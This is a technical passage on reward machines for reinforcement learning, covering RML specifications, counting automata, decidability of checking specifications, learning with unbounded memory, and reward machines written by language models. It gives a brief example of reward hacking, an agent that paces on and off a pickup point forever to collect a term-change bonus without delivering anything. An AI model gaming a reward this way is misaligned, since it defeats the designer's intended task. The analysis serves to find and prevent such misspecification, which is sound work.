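With four verdicts and a fixed bonus for a changed term, the machine can give at most eight different rewards, not counting the last line, which only encourages exploration. An ordinary reward machine can give any finite number of different rewards. To match that, an RML reward machine needs a rule that depends on the term itself. The design permits such a rule because the term is available.

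Donnelly and colleagues describe the bonus for a changed term as an automated form of reward shaping. Unlike the shaping that Levina and colleagues used for their Boolean machine, a fixed bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent may choose how many parcels to collect before delivering the same number, and the delivery point is ten steps from the pickup point. The discount factor is 0.9, as in their experiments. Collecting one parcel and delivering it earns 10 immediately and 110 ten steps later, a discounted total of about 48.4. But every pickup changes the term, so an agent that never delivers anything and just steps off the pickup point and back on forever earns 10 every second step, a discounted total of about 52.6.

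This cannot happen in their main experiment, because the term changes only a limited number of times before the task ends. A designer who uses the bonus elsewhere has to check whether the agent can keep changing the term without making progress.

### A number instead of repeated visits

For their main experiment, Donnelly and colleagues modified LetterEnv, the grid that Bester and colleagues introduced. The agent visits A once, and the event reports a number N. The agent must then visit B, then C, and then D exactly N times, where N is between 1 and 10. This is the RML specification, without the parts that skip steps on blank cells:

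```
Main = {let n; a(n) B<n>};
B<n> = b C<n>;
C<n> = c D<n>;
D<n> = if (n>0) d D<n-1> else all;
```

If A reports 2, the terms after the following events are `B<2>`, `C<2>`, `D<2>`, `D<1>` and `D<0>`:

| Event | Remaining term |
|---|---|
| A, reporting 2 | `B<2>` |
| B | `C<2>` |
| C | `D<2>` |
| D | `D<1>` |
| D | `D<0>`, which is `all` |

According to RML's definitions, the last verdict should be True, because `all` permits any continuation. Donnelly and colleagues report that completing the task gives Maybe True instead, and that True never occurs. This doesn't affect the agent as long as the reward of 100 is assigned to the verdict the monitor actually returns.

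They compared tabular Q-learning on this machine with ordinary and counterfactual Q-learning on a counting reward automaton, running each method 20 times for each value of N. For N up to 3, the agent with the RML machine learned faster than the counting agent with ordinary Q-learning but slower than the one with counterfactual Q-learning. For larger N, both counting agents failed.

They failed because their automaton had no transitions for larger numbers. Donnelly and colleagues gave it only three versions of A, for the values 1, 2 and 3, and say that the limit of 3 was arbitrary. Since N never exceeded 10, they could have listed seven more events, each with its own increment, without adding any states or counters. Even an ordinary reward machine could do this task with 33 states: the start, ten for the number after A, ten more for the number after B, ten for the remaining visits to D, success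 and failure.

The experiment therefore shows that the RML specification saves the designer work because it does not need a list of values, but it does not show that counting automata cannot do the task. They would fail in principle only if N had no upper limit, because no finite list of events and increments would then be long enough.

The difference in learning speed for small N is also weak evidence about the machines. With either machine, an agent using ordinary Q-learning has to learn about essentially the same situations, each defined by the agent's position, the stage of the task and a number. But the rewards differed. The counting automaton gave 1 for each step of progress and −1 for failure, with no large bonus for completing the task. Donnelly and colleagues also mention an exploration reward for the counterfactual agent but not for the ordinary counting agent. Either difference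 could explain why the agent with the RML machine learned faster.

### Learning with and without the term

The second experiment tested whether the agent needs to see the remaining term. The task was the same but with N fixed at 1, so the agent had to visit A, B, C and D once each. Donnelly and colleagues trained three agents for 1,000 episodes and, at each point, counted the successes in the previous 50 episodes. One agent used the RML reward machine, another used the same machine without the reward for a changed term, and the third used RMLGym.

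Both agents that saw the term learned to succeed every time. The intermediate reward generally sped up learning, although the agent without it reached a perfect success rate slightly earlier. Donnelly and colleagues suspect that random exploratory actions caused this difference. The agent with RMLGym did not learn the task reliably. Intermediate rewards cannot explain why it did worse than the other two, because one of them succeeded without those rewards.

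In the standard version of the grid, B appears in the cell where A was, so the agent has to leave the cell after visiting A and return for B before going to C. An agent that sees only its position and always takes the same action in the same place leaves the cell by the same route every time. If this route leads back to the cell, the agent keeps looping after visiting B, and if it leads to C first, the task fails. Such an agent can succeed only if some of its actions are random.

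The agents also had different learning settings, which makes the comparison harder to interpret than this argument implies. Donnelly and colleagues searched systematically for the RMLGym settings that performed best. The initial probability of a random action was 0.75 with a decay factor of 0.999, compared with 0.4 and 0.99 for the other agents. If the decay applies once per episode, the RMLGym agent still chose at random about 28% of the time at the end of training, while the others almost never did. At that rate, even an agent with a perfect policy would have failed in many episodes. The search may have favoured frequent random actions because an agent without memory depends on them.

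With N fixed at 1, the task is also regular, so a reward machine with a few states could replace the RML monitor. The experiment supports giving the agent the machine's memory, which reward machines have done from the start, but it does not test what RML adds.

### The threshold task

Donnelly and colleagues also compare how long a specification has to be. They use the threshold task described earlier, in which the agent, after N A's and a B, must go to C if N is below M and to D otherwise. They count "branches", meaning states or counters that explicitly represent different values of N:

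| Machine | Branches, according to Donnelly and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward machine | Grows in proportion to M |
| Counting reward automaton | Grows in proportion to M |
| RML reward machine | Constant |

The RML specification uses one parameter to count the A's and an if-else condition to compare the count with M, so only the number in the condition changes when M changes. The result for ordinary reward machines is also right, as explained earlier.

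For counting automata, Donnelly and colleagues reason that the zero test cannot show whether a counter has reached M. They conclude that a designer needs either M states or M counters, one for each possible value of N. But the automaton can count down from the threshold instead of up to it. The definition that Bester and colleagues give allows a transition to add any integer constant, so the first A can add M − 1 to a single counter. Each later A subtracts 1, unless the counter is already at zero. After N occurrences of A, the counter holds

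max(0, (M − 1) − (N − 1)) = max(0, M − N),

which is zero exactly when N is at least M. The zero test then selects the right branch. The complete automaton has three states besides the end:

| State | Event | Counter before | Change | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | A | 0 | +(M − 1) | counting | 0 |
| counting | A | above 0 | −1 | counting | 0 |
| counting | A | 0 | 0 | counting | 0 |
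| counting | B | any | 0 | choosing | 0 |
| choosing | C | above 0 | 0 | end | 1 |
| choosing | D | 0 | 0 | end | 1 |

Steps on blank cells change nothing, and any other letter ends the episode without a reward. For M = 3, the counter holds 2 after one A, 1 after two, and 0 after three or more. The agent must therefore go to C after one or two As and to D after three or more.

The number of states, counters and transitions is the same for every M, and only the constant on the first transition changes. Counting automata therefore need a constant number of branches for this task, just like RML, so the claim of linear growth is wrong.

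The countdown loosens the bound Γ on the counter. For M = 100 and episodes of 200 steps, Γ is 200 · 99 = 19,800, although the counter never exceeds 99. An agent that generates counterfactual experiences should therefore use the true maximum rather than Γ.

The countdown also keeps less information than the RML specification. Once N has reached M, further A's make no difference to the task and the counter stays at zero, but the parameter in the RML specification keeps growing, which adds terms that the agent has to learn about. With M = 3 and up to 20 A's, an agent in the counting stage has to distinguish 20 terms under the RML specification, but only three counter values under the countdown. A designer can avoid the extra terms by writing an RML specification that stops counting at M.

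RML has an advantage if the threshold is not a constant. Suppose an event at the start of each episode gives the threshold M, which can be any whole number. An RML specification can bind M to a variable and compare the count with it later. A counting automaton would need a separate transition for every possible threshold, because it cannot add a number it reads from an event to a counter.

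## What greater expressive power costs in learning and checking

A reward machine with counters, a stack or variables can have infinitely many configurations, and the product MDP then has infinitely many states. An agent can still learn in such a product, but without the usual guarantee of finding the best policy. The extra memory also makes specifications harder to check, because some basic questions that are decidable for finite reward machines are undecidable for machines with two counters.

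### Planning with infinitely many states

Value iteration, which needs the transition probabilities, starts with an estimate of 0 for the value V(x) of each product state x. It then repeatedly replaces each V(x) by

the maximum over all actions of: expected reward + γ · expected V(next state).

Varricchione and colleagues point out that this still converges for pushdown reward machines, even though the stack can have infinitely many different contents. The reward depends only on the machine's state, the events and the top stack symbol, so it takes finitely many values and its magnitude never exceeds some bound R.

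To see why this is enough, suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most D at every state. After one update they differ by at most γ · D, because the rewards are the same in both and γ multiplies the rest. An update that shrinks all differences by a fixed factor below 1 is called a contraction. The update leaves the true values unchanged, so the estimates move towards them, however many states there are. After k updates, every estimate is within γᵏ · R/(1 − γ) of its true value. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, 66 updates bring every error below 0.01.

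A planner can't update infinitely many states, but it doesn't have to if it computes only the value of the starting state. Its estimate after 66 updates depends only on states that the agent can reach within 66 steps. If a counter starts at 0 and changes by at most 1 per step, the planner can ignore all counts above 66.

The argument requires both discounting and bounded rewards. Varricchione and colleagues' definition allows γ = 1, but the updates then need not shrink the differences. An RML reward machine could also give a stored number as the reward, such as n for the nth visit, so rewards would have no maximum R. Discounting may still keep the values finite, but the proof would need a different measure of error.

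### Learning with infinitely many states

Q-learning learns from experience, without being given the transition probabilities. Krug and Neider list the conditions under which it converges to an optimal policy. The rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the agent can correct any initial error, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that random fluctuations die out.

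An infinite product makes the second condition hard to satisfy. At any point in training, the agent has visited only finitely many states, so infinitely many still have their initial estimates. In a task without episodes, it may never return to a configuration. For example, if a counter records every visit so far and never decreases, the agent cannot return to an earlier counter value.

Restarting the task helps only partly. In the version of LetterEnv where each visit to A has a 1/2 probability of turning the cell into B, any count can recur in a later episode, but only one episode in 524,288 reaches a count of 20, even if the agent visits A whenever it can. Its estimates for such counts would hardly change in a realistic training run. The standard convergence proofs also assume a finite table. Counterfactual experiences don't solve the problem either, because a single step would produce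 one experience for every possible count, and the agent would never finish its updates.

The simplest remedy is to end every episode after H steps. This changes the return of any policy by at most γᴴ · R/(1 − γ). For H = 100 and R = 1, that is about 0.0003 with γ = 0.9, but about 37 out of a possible 100 with γ = 0.99. A designer who wants distant rewards to affect the agent's choices therefore needs long episodes, which allow higher counts. The best action may also depend on the number of steps left, so the agent may need to observe that number. For example, an agent that chooses how many parcels to collect should stop collecting while it still has time to deliver them.

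Another remedy is to show the agent only part of the memory, as with top-k policies for stacks. A designer can do the same with a counter by showing the agent "10 or more" once the value reaches 10. This loses no reward in the task AᴺBCᴺ, where the agent only has to know whether any visits to C remain. It would lose reward in PaintWorld if there could be more than ten stains, because the agent has to request exactly the right amount of soap.

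A neural network can instead take the stored values as numeric inputs and apply what it learned at one count to others. Donnelly and colleagues note that this may improve learning, but that the state space is still infinite and no guarantee is restored. How well the network handles new counts depends on the task. The rule "keep visiting C while the counter is above 0" is the same at 50 as at 5, but when the right action depends on whether the count is odd or even, the network has no simple trend to extend.

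### Three questions about a specification

Training tests a specification only on the histories that the agent happens to produce. A program that analyses the machine itself can cover all histories at once. Suppose that a machine accepts a history if it gives a particular reward on the last step. A designer may then want to know:

- **Can the reward ever be earned?** If no history earns it, the conditions probably contradict each other. Automata theory calls this the non-emptiness problem.
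- **Do two specifications agree?** This is the equivalence problem, and it matters when somebody has simplified or translated a specification.
- **Does one specification imply the other?** This is the inclusion problem. It asks whether every history that earns the reward under the first also earns it under the second.

For finite reward machines, a program can do all three checks by searching a state diagram. To check whether the reward can be earned, it looks for a path from the start state to a transition that gives the reward. To test inclusion, it runs both machines in parallel and looks for a history that the first accepts and the second rejects. Machines with m and n states have at most m · n pairs of states, so this search always ends, and it finds such a history if inclusion fails. To test whether two specifications agree, the program tests inclusion in both directions.

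*Input-Driven Double-Head Pushdown Automata* (2017) uses the same argument to compare an unusual kind of stack machine with a regular language. The argument needs a machine for the complement, a way to run two machines together, and a test for non-emptiness, which checks whether a machine accepts any input. *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata* states that this test needs very little memory for finite automata.

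### Why two counters lose all three

A basic two-counter machine is a program without input. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, jumps if a counter is zero, or halts. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* (2018) uses this fact to show that inclusion is undecidable for timed automata, which measure time with clocks. The same fact rules out a general method for counting reward automata.

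Any two-counter program can be turned into a reward machine with one state per instruction. At each environment step, whatever the event, the machine carries out one instruction and gives no reward. When it reaches the halt instruction, it gives a reward of 1 and ends.

The machine rewards some history exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that decides whether such a machine ever gives a reward would solve the halting problem. An algorithm that decides whether two such machines reward the same histories would also solve it, because this machine agrees with one that never gives a reward exactly when the program never halts. The same comparison shows that the halting problem could be solved by an algorithm that decides whether every history rewarded by one machine is also rewarded by another.

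The construction needs only one move per environment step, so it also applies to the counting machines that the learning algorithms train. These machines always produce a reward on time, unlike machines whose silent moves may never stop. However, it is difficult to predict what the counting machines will do over all possible histories.

With a limit on episode length, the three questions become decidable again, because a program can examine every configuration that the machine can reach.

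The same construction works in RML with one definition per instruction and one parameter per counter, so all three questions are undecidable for RML too, even though the exact power of the language is unknown. After an incorrect sequence, a monitor should return False only if no continuation is correct. For a specification that follows a two-counter program, checking this means deciding whether the program will halt. No monitor can therefore always return the exact verdict, and a penalty attached to False may arrive late or never.

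### One counter, a stack or registers

A program can still check whether two specifications agree if each uses only one counter. Böhm, Göller and Jančar (2013) proved in *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete* that if two such automata differ, they differ on some word whose length is at most polynomial in their size. A search can therefore stop at that length, and it needs very little memory because it can build the word one event at a time. Checking whether a machine can ever give a reward is a special case, since a designer can compare the machine with one that never does.

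Inclusion is undecidable even for deterministic automata with one counter, as Prakash and Thejaswini (2022) note in *On History-Deterministic One-Counter Nets*, because two such automata have two counters between them. Suppose an event sequence lists the instructions a two-counter program executes and records at each jump whether the counter was zero. One automaton can accept the sequences that follow the program to its halt instruction and are right about the first counter. Another can accept the sequences that are wrong about the second counter. The second automaton accepts every sequence the first accepts exactly when the program never halts, since a halting run would give a sequence that is right about both counters. Deciding inclusion would therefore decide whether a two-counter program halts, which is undecidable. *Parametrized Universality Problems for One-Counter Nets* (2020) describes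 a related proof from Leslie Valiant's 1973 thesis, which also uses the runs of a two-counter machine.

The zero test causes this. Hofman and Totzke (2014), in *Trace Inclusion for One-Counter Nets Revisited*, study machines whose counter cannot go below zero and cannot be tested for zero. They show that inclusion is decidable when the second machine is deterministic. Such a machine can enforce "never deliver more parcels than you have picked up", but not "deliver all of them".

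Géraud Sénizergues proved that equivalence is decidable for deterministic machines with a stack. *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars* (2010) gives a shorter proof. Böhm and colleagues report an enormous gap between the best known upper and lower bounds on the computation, so decidability doesn't guarantee a practical tool. Inclusion is undecidable for these machines because a stack can simulate one counter.

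Register automata do better, even though their values come from an infinite set. They can only test values for equality, so a program need only consider which values are equal. *Relating timed and register automata* (2010) states that the non-emptiness problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is decidable but probably takes exponential time in the worst case. *Bisimilarity in fresh-register automata* (Murawski, Ramsay and Tzevelekos, 2020) shows that deciding whether two deterministic automata differ is NP-complete if no two registers may hold the same value. To check whether a language is included in that of a deterministic register automaton, *Determinisability of register and timed automata* (2021) combines complement and product as for finite automata. This depends on determinism, which reward machines already have. Piórkowski notes that the complement of a nondeterministic register automaton's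 language may not be recognised by any register automaton.

The table covers deterministic machines without a limit on episode length:

| Machine | Can the reward ever be earned? | Do two specifications agree? | Does one imply the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | Decidable: *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata* | Decidable: argument in *Input-Driven Double-Head Pushdown Automata* | Decidable: the same argument in *Input-Driven Double-Head Pushdown Automata* |
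| One counter | Decidable: special case of equivalence in Böhm and colleagues | Decidable: Böhm and colleagues | Undecidable: Prakash and Thejaswini |
| One stack | Decidable: special case of equivalence | Decidable: *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars* | Undecidable: follows from one counter in Prakash and Thejaswini |
| Registers, equality tests only | Decidable: *Relating timed and register automata* | Decidable: Murawski and colleagues | Decidable: *Determinisability of register and timed automata* |
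| Two counters | Undecidable: from halting in *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* | Undecidable: the same reduction | Undecidable: the same reduction |

Many requirements a designer would want to check are regular, such as "no reward after a broken decoration". A program can test these for machines with one counter or one stack. It runs a finite automaton for the requirement alongside the machine, and the combination still has only one counter or stack. The program checks whether this combination can give a reward after the requirement has been violated.

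This would have caught the mistake in the counting machine for AᴺBCᴺ. Every rewarded history should consist of A's, then one B, then C's, which is a regular requirement. In the version of the machine that gives the reward without a delay, the shortest violations, such as ACBC, have four events. Matching the numbers of A's and C's is not a regular requirement, but a designer could check it by comparing the machine with a second, independently written one-counter machine.

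### Inferring a machine from traces

A program can also infer a reward machine from traces, which are recorded histories with their rewards. Krug and Neider's LSRM and an earlier method for ordinary reward machines, JIRP, both keep a hypothesis and replace it whenever the environment gives a reward that the hypothesis did not predict.

If the true machine has n states and there are finitely many events and rewards, this process can make only finitely many mistakes. A search that tries smaller machines first never goes beyond n states, because the true machine fits every trace. There are finitely many machines with at most n states, and each counterexample permanently rules out the current hypothesis. The learned machine may still be wrong about histories the agent never produces.

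If no finite machine can represent the task, the process may never settle. Suppose the agent earns a reward for delivering as many parcels as it picked up. A finite machine can fit any finite list of traces, if necessary with one state for each recorded history. A larger number of parcels produces another counterexample, and the program adds more states. The traces alone can never prove that the task needs a counter, so somebody has to choose to look for one.

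A program could search through counting automata in the same way, running each candidate on the traces. There are finitely many candidates once the numbers of states and counters and the size of the increments are limited, but the number grows very quickly. Bester and colleagues, Varricchione and colleagues, and Donnelly and colleagues all train agents on machines that somebody has already written. Böhm and colleagues cite two works with polynomial-time learning algorithms for one-counter automata, though they could not verify the proof of a related claim in one of those works.

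Methods for inferring registers are more developed. Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues infer register automata with two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the system accepts a particular sequence, and an equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and returns a counterexample if it is not. For example, if order(417) followed by deliver(417) earns a reward but order(417) followed by deliver(82) does not, the automaton must store the order's address.

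The main drawback of greater expressive power is the number of tests that learning requires. To learn how two further values affect the outcome after a sequence with one value, a learning method must try five patterns of equal and different values. After a sequence with three different values, it must try 17. Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues reduce the number of tests by reusing information from earlier tests about which values matter.

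Consider a system that accepts palindromes of up to three values. To show that the histories "0" and "0, 0" need different states, the algorithm adds two more zeros to each. The first becomes a palindrome of length three, which the system accepts, and the second becomes too long. This takes one test per history instead of five.

If a register automaton for the language exists, the algorithm always finds an automaton with the fewest possible states. It needed significantly fewer tests than its two predecessors on benchmarks that included five implementations of DTLS, a protocol for secure communication.

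Applying this to rewards would take more work. A tester can send a server any sequence of messages, but an agent has to make events happen in its environment, and some sequences may be impossible or take a long time to produce. The algorithm can also only check whether values are equal, so it could infer "deliver to the address that placed the order" but not "go back at least as far as you came". It cannot infer "never visit the same address twice", because no register automaton can express that rule.

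### Rewards as arbitrary programs

The most expressive option is to let the reward be any program that takes the whole history as input. Zhou and Li's version of symbolic reward machines comes close, since its guards and rewards can depend on the entire trajectory.

Krug and Neider object that the automaton is then unnecessary. This is true in theory, because a machine with one state and a sufficiently general reward function could express any task that a program can evaluate. But the single state would carry no information about the past, so the reward would be Markovian only if the agent observed the history itself. A history never repeats within an episode, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a table of estimates would be of little use. Counterfactual experiences would not help either, because there would be no other machine states to imagine.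 No general method could answer the three questions about such programs, because the programs include two-counter machines.

A designer doesn't have to use all this freedom. In Zhou and Li's method, the user writes the machine's structure and leaves holes for certain values, which an algorithm fills in. The states can still show a reader the stages of the task, and the guards may be simple. Krug and Neider object that the algorithm cannot infer the structure, so the user has to supply a new one for each task and environment.

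### Two responses to misspecified rewards

Donnelly and colleagues argue that expressive power protects against misspecified rewards because it lets a designer state the task more precisely. This is reasonable when a weaker language would force the designer to approximate. For example, a designer who cannot require equal numbers of pickups and deliveries might reward each pickup instead, and the agent would then collect parcels without delivering them.

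Greater expressive power can also make a specification easier for people to read. The finite machine for picking up, scanning and delivering up to 100 parcels has 5,153 states, which a program can analyse but a person would struggle to read. A counting machine for the same task fits in a short table. If the count has a known limit, a designer can write the counting machine and have a program expand it into a finite machine for checking.

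But several mistakes in published specifications were not caused by a lack of expressive power. The counting machine for AᴺBCᴺ rewards ACBC, the labelling function in the maze reports moves into walls, and Donnelly and colleagues' bonus for changing the term can encourage endless pacing in other tasks.

Checking the automaton alone is useful but far from sufficient, because it would reveal only the first of these three mistakes. The second is in the labelling function, and finding the third requires working out which policy earns the most reward in a particular environment.

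There is little direct evidence on which approach prevents more errors. Bester and colleagues measured code complexity and Donnelly and colleagues counted branches, but neither group tested how often people make mistakes when writing or reading the specifications. Without such tests, the safest choice is usually the weakest machine that expresses the task exactly. A threshold needs only finitely many states, and one counter is enough to check that two counts match. A second counter is worth adding only if the task requires it, because no program can check every two-counter machine.

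### Machines written from natural language

Language models may soon write reward machines in place of designers. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) describe a system that starts from a task description in ordinary language. A language model lists the relevant events, splits the task into subtasks, writes a small reward machine for each, and combines them. A second model, which can interpret images, serves as the labelling function. In grid navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D environment, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained with rewards from other methods that use such image models.

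The machines the language model writes are still ordinary finite-state reward machines, so a program can answer all three questions about them. This helps when no person has written the specification. For example, a designer could have the model write the machine twice and test whether the two versions agree.

Having finitely many states also makes labelling errors easier to handle. The image model sometimes reports events that did not happen or misses ones that did, so RM-VLM keeps a probability for each machine state instead of tracking a single current state. The language model also supplies facts about the environment, such as that a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, so a false report of an open drawer cannot move the machine to success too early.

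A counter would be harder to protect in this way, because the system would need a probability for every value the counter might hold, and the errors would add up. If the image model had an independent 1% chance of missing each pickup and made no other errors, a counter would be correct after 100 pickups only about 37% of the time. A machine that only tracks whether there have been at least three pickups would almost certainly be correct by then.
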